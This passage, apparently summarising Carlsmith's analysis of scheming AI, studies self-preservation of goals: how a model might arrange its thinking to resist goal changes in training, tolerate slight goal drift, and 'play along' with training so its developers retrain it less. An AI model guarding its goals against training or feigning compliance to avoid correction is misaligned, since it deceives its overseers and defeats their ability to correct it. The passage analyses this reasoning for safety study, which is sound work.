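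A model might instead try to arrange its thinking so that it would perform badly if its goal changed. Training would then tend to preserve the goal. Carlsmith thinks this would be hard for any model that isn't far more capable than people, because the model would have to detect even tiny changes in its goal, and training might remove the arrangement.

Guarding a goal can be worthwhile even if it only partly works. A model that wanted paperclips might accept becoming one that wanted blue paperclips, since painting them would reduce its output only a little. Carlsmith suggests that agents whose goals often change slightly would achieve very little if they refused to help any successor whose goals differed from theirs, so we should expect them to tolerate some changes.

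The present-goal standard gives the same advice. Suppose an agent would produce 10 units of A if it could keep its goal intact, but training will change the goal whatever it does. If it plays along, it will end up with a similar goal and produce 6 units. If it resists openly, its developers will retrain it more heavily and it will produce 1. It should therefore play along. Similarly, Carlsmith says that someone already trapped in the desert might stack bricks as well as possible, because a failed escape could lead the machine to alter their brain even more.
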